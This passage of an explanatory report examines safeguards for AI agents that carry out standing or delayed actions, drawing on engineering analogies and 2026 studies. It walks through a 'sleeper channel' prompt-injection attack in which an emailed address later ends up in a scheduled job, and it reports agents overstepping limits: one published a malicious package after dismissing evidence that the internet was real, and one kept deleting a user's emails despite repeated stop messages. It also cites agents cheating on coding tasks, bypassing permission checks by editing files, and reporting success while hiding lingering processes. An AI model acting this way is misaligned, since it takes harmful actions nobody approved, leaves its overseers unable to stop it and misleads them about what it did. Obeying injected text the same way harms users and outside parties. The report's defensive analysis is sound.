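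The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. This is a small amount, and the scripts and the scheduled job matter more because they stayed on the owner's server after the requests that led to them. The results show that a brief request can create a process with no limit on its exposure time, and that an agent may report success without making this clear. The researchers were trying to cause loops, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

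Owners can also make the opposite mistake. Before these tests, one owner panicked and shut down one of two agents that seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

### Quiet hours and obsolete tasks

Developers have built various limits on when an agent may act. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and the developers' instructions to the model in twelve open-source projects, including AI companions, assistants and components for both. They did not run the software, so they could not test how reliably the limits work.

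Some limits are in the code, which can block an action whatever the model outputs. Others are only in the *prompt*, the written instructions given to the model.

| Software | Situation | What happens | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient, an assistant | Quiet hours | Holds notifications until later | Code |
| N.E.K.O, a companion | The user has said goodbye | Pauses contact | Code |
| GAIA, an assistant | A scheduled task comes due | Checks the task's recorded status first | Code |
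| GAIA | A run has started for an obsolete task | Tells the model to stop without notifying the user | Prompt |
| dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on | The model has nothing to send | Stays silent only if the model writes a particular marker | Code, but it sends by default |

The last of these, dylan-heartbeat, is not fail-safe. It wakes the model after the user has been silent for a set time, and normally sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone. If the model writes "There's nothing to say" instead of the marker, the user receives that as a message. Feng and colleagues recommend software that sends nothing unless the model actively chooses to send something. With that design, the same mistake would cause a missed message instead of an unwanted one.

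GAIA's two checks, a status check in code and a prompt to the model, cover different cases. Suppose a user asks it to order a cake for Friday's party and later mentions that the party is off. If nothing updates the task's status, the code will let the order go ahead, and only the model can detect that it no longer makes sense. The status check is dependable but covers few situations, while the prompt covers more but works only if the model follows it. An order that costs money should have both checks.

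Quiet hours can also make a message out of date. If Sentient held a last-train warning until seven the next morning, it would be useless. Like the lander's stored touchdown signal, a held message needs a fresh check or an expiry time.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One said that her agent had changed files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She then restricted it to reading files. In these interviews, people tended to add enforced limits only after something had gone wrong.

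### Outside text that waits inside an agent

All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. The model reads a manager's instruction alongside a stranger's email, with nothing that reliably separates them. A *prompt injection* is outside text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. Most research looks at attacks that take effect within a single session.

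*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a delayed attack called a *sleeper channel*. Outside text enters an agent, remains stored in some form, and influences an action later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

In the paper's main example, a stranger emails a tip about a daily computer "health check", with a web address to send the results to. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address. Days later the owner says, "set up that daily health-check we got the email about." The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that sends the results to the stranger. The scheduler accepts jobs only from the owner, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the owner did ask for a health check. The owner can see that the agent is creating a scheduled job, but not that the address came from a stranger.

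Maloyan and Namiot sort these attacks by where the text waits and how far from its entry point it takes effect. It can wait in the current conversation, in long-term memory, in a skill that the agent has written, in a file or in a scheduled job. It can take effect in the same session, in a later one, through a different channel, on the owner's contacts, or outside the agent altogether. This gives 25 combinations. Five are impossible, since text that exists only in today's conversation cannot affect tomorrow's, for example. Earlier research covered two, and the paper illustrates four more:

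| Where the text waits | Where it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Another channel | A note from one email influences a later email to somebody else |
| A skill | Another channel | A request in a group chat leads to a skill that the agent later uses in private chats |
| A file | Outside the agent | The agent copies a line from a web page into a settings file, and the owner's computer runs it later |
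| A scheduled job | Outside the agent | The health check sends its results to a stranger |

A filter that screens incoming messages for suspicious text could miss all four, because the text may look harmless when it arrives and the later trigger may be an ordinary request from the owner.

### Checking where an action came from

Maloyan and Namiot propose a check that runs outside the model. The software labels each piece of text with its source, and anything made from several pieces inherits all their labels. If S(x) is the set of sources behind x, and the agent makes x from a and b, then

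S(x) = S(a) ∪ S(b)

where ∪ means that the new set contains everything in either of the old ones. Before an action with consequences, such as creating a scheduled job, the software looks at the action's full set of sources. The action can go ahead if the owner trusts every source in the set, or if the owner has approved that exact action.

The health-check job has two sources, the owner and the stranger, so the software blocks it. Rewording the note would not remove the stranger's label, because any text the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context. To override the block, the owner has to send an approval from a separate device, through a channel the model cannot use. The approval expires, works only once, and covers the job's exact contents, so it would no longer match if the agent changed the address.

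The evidence for this design is thin. Maloyan and Namiot first tested whether a warning in the model's context would be enough. They gave an unnamed model OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content, the stored note and the owner's request. The model created a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials and returned an empty result in the other. In a two-stage version, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 75 to nearly 100 per cent for the first test and 35 to 93 per cent for the second. They report no trials without the warning, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

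They offer a proof that the check lets an action through only if the owner trusts all the action's sources or has approved it. The proof rests on seven assumptions. One is that every read and write passes through a checkpoint, which would be hard to achieve in a program that can install new software. Their code implements five of the ten checkpoints. In a simulation, it blocked the health-check job and allowed a job that came only from the owner. Nobody has yet deployed the check or tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. A larger study is planned.

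The check could also be inconvenient. An action inherits the labels of everything the model has read in that session, so after one email from a stranger, every later action with consequences would need approval. An owner who has to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

Tracking sources would not solve the studio's main problem either, because it protects against strangers but not against incidental triggers from people the owner trusts. Harrow's email triggers the deletion, so Harrow is always one of the deletion's sources. Unless the manager lists Harrow as trusted, every deletion needs approval, however clear the notice. But if Harrow is listed, its remark about its printer will pass the check, just as it would pass the sender check in the studio's log.

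### A keyboard sale under "Always"

In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent arranged to sell Matt Robb's keyboard under a permission set to "Always". No attacker was involved. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, this permission let Muse message buyers on Facebook Marketplace, and Robb could have chosen a one-time permission instead. He had also entered his address in a template for the replies.

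Muse agreed a price with a buyer and arranged for him to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 pm. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives these times from Robb's screenshots.

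The price was probably much lower than the $600 Mint reported. NDTV Profit says the screenshots show a listing at CA$15, and Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address, finalised a sale deal* also gives $15. Mint mentions an error in how the price was displayed, which may explain the difference.

Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or buying things. Robb gave it permission to send messages by choosing "Always", so that one answer applied to every message that followed. On Marketplace, a message can answer a question, give out an address or accept an offer, and his choice removed the approval step for all three. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes between permission for a task and approval of each action within it.

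The reply at 9:27 was a separate mistake. Somebody had prepared a sentence that was true only when Robb was at home, and the software apparently sent it without checking whether he was. Asking Robb to approve the price would not have prevented this. Muse later suggested changing its automatic replies so that it would not say he was home without confirmation.

Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without asking him. Like the rules GAIA's developers put in its prompt, this instruction probably works only if the model follows it. Withdrawing the "Always" permission should be more reliable, because software outside the model can enforce it, but Robb would then have to approve every message.

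This account comes mostly from Robb's posts and screenshots, and from what he said after reviewing the records with Meta. NDTV Profit notes that the screenshots do not explain why Muse acted as it did. The harm was small. The two men cleared up the misunderstanding, and SMARTmania reports that the buyer came back and bought something else.

### A package that stayed armed after publication

Robb could have stopped Muse by withdrawing its permission. But an agent can also create something that acts on its own, as Claude Mythos 5 did during a security test.

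Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI model had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model published a package with hidden malicious code on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package.

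The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's login credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic says the model did not know this company existed when it published the package.

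Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

Anthropic has since revised its account of these tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* covers the company's September report.

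| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which a model broke into real systems | 3 | 4 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who ran the package | "15 real systems" | 15 "third parties" |

The July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a separate batch, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. That batch contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The number 15 has not changed, but 15 systems could belong to fewer than 15 organisations. The July wording is safer because it comes directly from Anthropic and is narrower.

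Anthropic's explanation has changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people want. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for "motivated reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that the internet is real, and for recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It called these findings preliminary and said that the misleading set-up had contributed. According to SecurityWeek, in September Anthropic remained more concerned about the Mythos 5 case than about the other three.

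The package was itself a prepared action. Once published, any installation could trigger its code, and the model controlled neither who would install it nor when. The scanner triggered it incidentally, even though its job was to find packages like this one. Stopping the model would not have disabled the package, which remained a risk until PyPI's security systems removed it.

PyPI's one-hour response was quick, but far too slow to prevent the first installation. The fifteen installations in that hour averaged one every four minutes. If they occurred randomly at a constant average rate, PyPI would have had to remove the package within about 25 seconds to keep the chance of any installation below 10 per cent. Scanners may well install new packages soon after they appear, which would leave even less time. Removal also did not help systems that had already run the code.

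The best time to intervene was before publication. Anthropic now runs a monitor during its own evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the monitor detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

The scripts in *Agents of Chaos* also kept running after the task that created them, but they were on the owner's server, where the owner could find and stop them. The package ran on other people's computers. A hazard log for an agent should therefore list anything the agent has left elsewhere and how to withdraw it. Suppose the studio's agent emailed Harrow a link that would delete the folder when somebody opened it. Cancelling the standing task would leave the link working. Some email security software opens links automatically to check them, so the folder could be deleted before anybody at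 Harrow read the message.

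## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

The safeguards for fuzes, fire systems and spacecraft are designed for actions that somebody chose in advance. The design studio's agent chooses its command only when Harrow's email arrives, and it may take hundreds of other actions in the same hour. Most of the engineering rules still apply to the agent, but software outside the model has to enforce them, and several need extra conditions.

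### Independent inhibits and the OpenClaw deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting emails without asking.

Yue said the agent lost her instruction during *compaction*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the session, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

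A Meta AI director messaged an OpenClaw agent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about three minutes, but it kept running commands to clear out her old emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, but an AI wrote that summary.

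Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because some "be proactive" instructions may have remained in the agent's files. Yue had deleted all she could find but did not know whether she had missed any, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest deletions but not carry them out, and compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletion.

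| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, if the user repeated the rule | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five follow-up messages, so they were not fully separate trials.

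Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The summaries lost about 6 per cent of requirements about what to build, but 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest this happens because a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions.

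They also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth about two, although the software's instructions were to keep the user's constraints. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

Software can store such rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues retained more than 90 per cent of the rules this way, compared with an average of 17 per cent with the ordinary summaries they tested. This solves most of the memory problem, but the model may still fail to follow the rules.

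### Whether a written rule or a second model is an independent inhibit

The case against counting either as an independent inhibit has four premises:

1. An independent inhibit must still hold when the part it guards against fails.
2. In an agent, the part it guards against is the model, which decides whether the trigger has occurred and what to do about it.
3. A rule in the model's context can stop an action only by changing what the model does.
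4. A second model that reads the same text can make the same mistake as the first.

Premise 1 is the requirement that fuze designers apply to their two locks. Premise 2 is usually true, but there are exceptions. For example, if a mail server redelivers an old message, the fault lies outside the model, and a written rule to ignore messages more than a week old could help.

The evidence for premise 3 is strong. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user had repeated the rule. Salle and colleagues found that their agents began to cheat before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so forgetting cannot explain why the cheating started.

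Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, because two models can read the same input and make different mistakes. In the smart-speaker tests, Amazon's second check let through about half of the false activations, while Microsoft's let through about 4 per cent. If an agent wrongly accepted one email in 1,000, a second check like Amazon's would cut this to about one in 2,000, and one like Microsoft's to about one in 25,000. One could also object that no two fuze locks are totally independent either.

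This is a good argument for using a second model, but it does not justify multiplying the two error rates. The models may share mistakes, so a designer has to test the second model on the first one's mistakes. Even then, the result may not hold against an attacker who looks for text that fools both. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, accepts that a reviewing model with a fresh context may be less biased towards confirming the first model's work, but says this does not make it organisationally independent.

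A second model also cannot stop an action that it does not check. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, a coding agent. In the test, 37 per cent of the actions that changed something bypassed the check because the agent made them by editing files. The system missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have caught, but the test used deliberately ambiguous cases, so this figure probably overstates its error rate in ordinary use.

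The rule about independent inhibits therefore holds for agents, but the inhibit has to work whatever the model writes. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mailbox but not delete from it, losing her instruction would have done no harm, though she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant more access later. Tallam also cites a study in which enforcement outside the model raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that software should decide on permission at each tool call, instead of trusting the agent with broad permission from the start.

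### Enabling signals

In the inbox experiment, "continue" was an incidental trigger. People type it many times a day for other reasons, so it is a poor enabling signal for deleting emails. A typed "yes" has the same weakness, and the model may also treat it as the answer to a different question.

The unique-signal rule holds for agents if the approval arrives through a channel that the model cannot write to. Maloyan and Namiot proposed a check that works this way, but it has not yet been tried. Software can attach a long random number to each approval, which makes an accidental match even less likely than with a weapon's 24-event signal. The main change is that the approval must name the exact action, because an agent can do many things, while a strong link always does the same thing when it opens.

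### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can be genuine and unrevoked but no longer apply because the thing it concerned has changed. Suppose the studio manager approves deleting Harrow's folder on Monday. On Tuesday a designer saves new work there, and on Wednesday the agent deletes the whole folder, including the new work, which the manager never approved deleting.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced this failure in a coding agent that ran several sessions at once:

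1. Session 1 read a file, which we can call revision 7, and asked for approval to change it.
2. Session 2 obtained its own approval and saved revision 8.
3. The software released Session 1's approval. It checked who had asked, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether anybody had withdrawn the permission. Everything matched.
4. Session 1's text replaced revision 8, and Session 2's work was gone.

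The software never compared the file's current revision with the one Session 1 had read. The researchers added this comparison and tested it in three other ways.

| Test | Cases | Overwrites without the comparison | Overwrites with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live run with an outdated approval | 1 | 1 | Not run |
| Constructed cases | 300 | 160 | 0 |
| Replays of recorded runs, with another edit added | 7 | 7 | 0 |
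| Simulated timings | 4,000 | 1,502 | 0 |

In 160 of the 300 constructed cases, the file had changed since the approval. In the other 140, the file was unchanged or somebody had approved the write again after the change. The software with the comparison carried out all 140 of these writes, so it prevented false firings without causing any failures on demand in this test.

The single live overwrite shows that the failure can happen in working software. It came from eight live runs, of which three failed during setup and others tested cancelled or rejected approvals. The larger numbers mostly confirm the expected result, because software that never checks the revision cannot detect a change to it. None of the tests measured how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

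A time limit on approvals would not prevent a file from changing while an agent waits for approval. Another session can change the file in less than a second, and even a one-minute limit would often expire before a careful reviewer responded.

### Why the check and the write must be one step

Even a correct comparison can fail to protect the file if another session saves between the comparison and the write. Suppose the software checks the file and finds revision 7, as approved. Five milliseconds later Session 2 saves revision 8, and five milliseconds after that the software overwrites it with Session 1's text.

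A shorter gap makes this rarer but does not prevent it. If other sessions save the file once a minute at random moments, a save will fall within a gap of 0.01 seconds about once in 6,000 writes. An agent that makes 10,000 such writes would lose somebody's work once or twice.

The storage system can prevent a file from changing between the agent's check and its write if it accepts the instruction "write this only if the file is still at revision 7". It blocks other changes to the file until it has compared the revision number and, if it matches, written the file. Programmers call such an indivisible step *atomic*.

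Many actions can't be checked and carried out in one atomic step. When an agent sends an email, the recipient's system has no revision number to compare. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, acknowledges that protection against outdated actions depends on what the receiving system can do. For an email, the best available option is to check as late as possible before sending.

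The revision comparison also detects only changes to the file or folder itself. If Harrow extends its contract on Tuesday and nobody touches the folder, the revision still matches, but there is no longer a reason to delete the folder. Shajari deals with a similar change by numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, an agent's trade order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, so the gateway rejects the old order. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

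A firing-time check should therefore cover everything the approval depended on. For the studio, that means checking that nobody has used or withdrawn the approval, that the folder is at the approved revision, that the contract register still shows "ended", and that the agent still has permission to delete. Koch proposes a similar recheck just before an action takes effect, and notes that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown. In that case the agent should find out whether the action happened before trying again, or it might make the same payment twice.

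A strict check also blocks some actions that would have been fine. If a designer corrects a typing error in Harrow's folder, its revision changes and the manager has to approve the deletion again. The delay matters little for a deletion that can wait a day, but it matters more for an urgent repair.

### Time limits and use limits

Agents can act so fast that even a short exposure time may be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a minute under a time-limited permission. If somebody revokes the permission with 10 minutes left, but the revocation doesn't reach the systems that accept it, the agent can take 1,000 unwanted actions. A permission that is good for only 5 uses would limit the agent to 5 actions, however fast it works.

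*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives general limits on how many unwanted actions an agent can take after somebody revokes its permission. If the permission expires after T minutes and the agent takes v actions a minute, the limit is v × T. For a permission with n uses, it is n. Parakhin simulated both kinds of permission, along with two other methods.

| Method | Unwanted actions by a fast sales agent | Unwanted actions by slower banking agents (average) |
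|---|---|---|
| Permission expires after a fixed time | 6,000 | 30 |
| Permission expires after a fixed number of uses | 50 | 32 |
| Software checks periodically for revocation | 2,400 | 35 |
| Software notifies every agent of a revocation | 500 | 15 |

The sales agent took 100 actions in each of 60 time steps, so the formula gives 6,000. The use limit gave no advantage in the banking case, where the agents acted slowly and the timed permissions had only 20 steps left at revocation.

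A use limit alone can leave a permission open for a long time. An agent that deletes one folder a year could keep a five-use permission for five years. A time limit alone can allow too many actions. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests permissions that last about five minutes before the agent has to renew them. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute could still take 500 in that time, so a fast agent needs a use limit as well. A designer can apply both limits and let the permission end when it reaches either. The number of unwanted actions then can't exceed the use limit, and it may be lower if the time runs out first.

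Renewing a permission takes time. Parakhin calculates that if a renewal takes as long as one action, a 50-use limit adds 2 per cent to the work and a 10-use limit adds 10 per cent. A limit can also interrupt a job partway through. If the studio's agent has to move eight related files and its permission covers only five moves, the files may end up split between two places.

Short-lived permissions can still work with standing tasks that wait for months. The studio's agent can keep the instruction from September but wait until Harrow's notice arrives to request permission to delete. This shortens the exposure time of the power to delete, though not of the instruction itself.

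### Holding with a deadline

An agent needs a defined safe state for when it cannot complete a check. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) recommends that an action go ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. The design also lets software pause or defer an action, reduce the agent's permissions, or pass the decision to a person.

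*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed rules. Each check returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and the software never treats "unknown" as "pass". If a check fails, the software refuses the action. If the result is unknown but may become clear later, the software holds the action and records what it is waiting for, a deadline and what to do if the deadline passes.

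Suppose Harrow's notice arrives while the contract register is offline. The studio's software could hold the deletion until the register returns, then cancel it and tell the manager if the register is still offline on Friday. But a different task could need the opposite default. If somebody asked an agent to cancel a subscription before it renewed, letting the request expire would cost them another year's fee.

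A held action is also a prepared action, triggered when the register becomes available again. If the register comes back on Thursday, the software must repeat all the checks, including those that passed on Monday. Otherwise the action would rely on outdated approvals, which a check at firing time should catch.

The OpenClaw case suggests two further rules. Software could treat compaction like a lost sensor signal and limit the agent to reading until the user confirms the instructions again. A stop control should also work outside the model, by cutting off the agent's access to its tools, because Yue's messages were only more text for an agent that was already not following her instructions.

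The safe-state rule carries over well to AI agents in principle, but the evidence for these designs is limited. Wang, He and colleagues tested some of the decision rules with prepared examples but not in a working service, and Tallam tested only the core of the policy software.

### When people approve too much

Expiry dates, rechecks and holds all create more requests for approval. The main objection to these safeguards is that people who see too many requests stop reading them, or avoid them with a setting such as Matt Robb's "Always".

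*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam) cites one system that passes 6.1 per cent of actions to a person. At 100 actions a minute, even that small share would mean about six requests a minute.

Requiring approval for fewer actions may catch more mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, and a manager who has to approve all of them notices 30 per cent of the bad ones. A manager who has to approve only the five that the software rates riskiest might read carefully enough to notice 90 per cent of the bad ones among them. If those five include 60 per cent of all bad actions, the manager would catch 54 per cent of the total instead of 30. If the software is poor at picking out risky actions and the five include only 20 per cent of the bad ones, the manager would catch only 18 per cent of the total.

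These figures are illustrative, and a designer would need to measure the real ones, for example by adding harmless false requests and counting how many the manager approves. The objection is strong against asking about every action, but much weaker against asking about a few irreversible ones.

### Limits on damage

Limits on damage carry over most easily because they work even when no one knows why the agent went wrong. If Yue's mail software had paused after ten deletions, she would have lost at most ten emails before deciding whether to continue. That would be true whether the cause was compaction or a leftover instruction to be proactive. The evidence for such a limit is mostly arithmetic, but it does not depend on an estimate of the model's reliability.

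The system where the damage would happen, such as the mail server or file store, has to count the actions and enforce the limit. A limit on the agent's "delete" tool would not help if the agent could run a script that deletes the same files.

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take does not limit the damage each one can do. Parakhin notes that an attacker who controls an agent could use its few remaining actions to do as much damage as possible. One action can delete a whole folder or send a client list to a stranger, so the studio would also need to limit how many files one command can affect and who can receive them.

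Some harm comes from combinations of actions. Reading a confidential folder and emailing an outside supplier may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both could leak the folder's contents. Tallam's five-plane design can block outside messages once the agent has read confidential material in the same session. This would also block some harmless messages, such as one telling the supplier a meeting time.

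Undo periods work for deleted files but not for disclosed information. If an agent reads 50 customer records and then loses permission to access them, it can still use any that remain in its context.

### The agent's own judgement

Unlike a relay, which closes whenever enough current flows, a model can assess whether the action still makes sense. The studio's agent might see that Harrow's remark concerned a printing contract, or that a designer saved new work in the folder that morning. Supporters of relying on the model's judgement can fairly argue that no list of fixed checks will cover every such case.

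The same ability lets a model find reasons to dismiss good evidence, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it concluded it was in a simulation and published its malicious package.

The inbox experiment is the closest published test of this dispute. After compaction, the agent avoided unapproved deletions in 70 out of 100 sessions, or 87 if the user had repeated the rule. This shows some restraint, but does not measure how well the agent recognises a false trigger, because in some sessions it may have been busy with other work. The experiment also tested only one fairly small model on one task. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed and the 81 per cent miss rate that Tallam cites are both evidence against relying on a model's judgement, but neither study tested a standing task waiting for its trigger.

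A more direct test would be to give an agent a standing task and send it a mix of real triggers and near misses. The tester would count how often the agent acted on a near miss and how often it failed to act on a real trigger, then compare both counts with those from a simple check in code.

Until such tests exist, it is safest to use an agent's judgement only as a veto. The agent can stop an action that has passed every enforced check, but it cannot release one that has failed a check. Suppose the studio's checks let through ten false notices a year across all its clients, and the agent recognises six of them. The studio then wrongly deletes files four times a year instead of ten. If the agent also wrongly refuses one genuine notice in 20, the studio will keep some files too long unless each refusal goes to the manager.

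The agent's veto will stop helping if people rely on it instead of the other checks, as the Forrestal's officers relied on the safety pins. The studio would make a similar mistake if it dropped the register check because the agent had refused six bad deletions.
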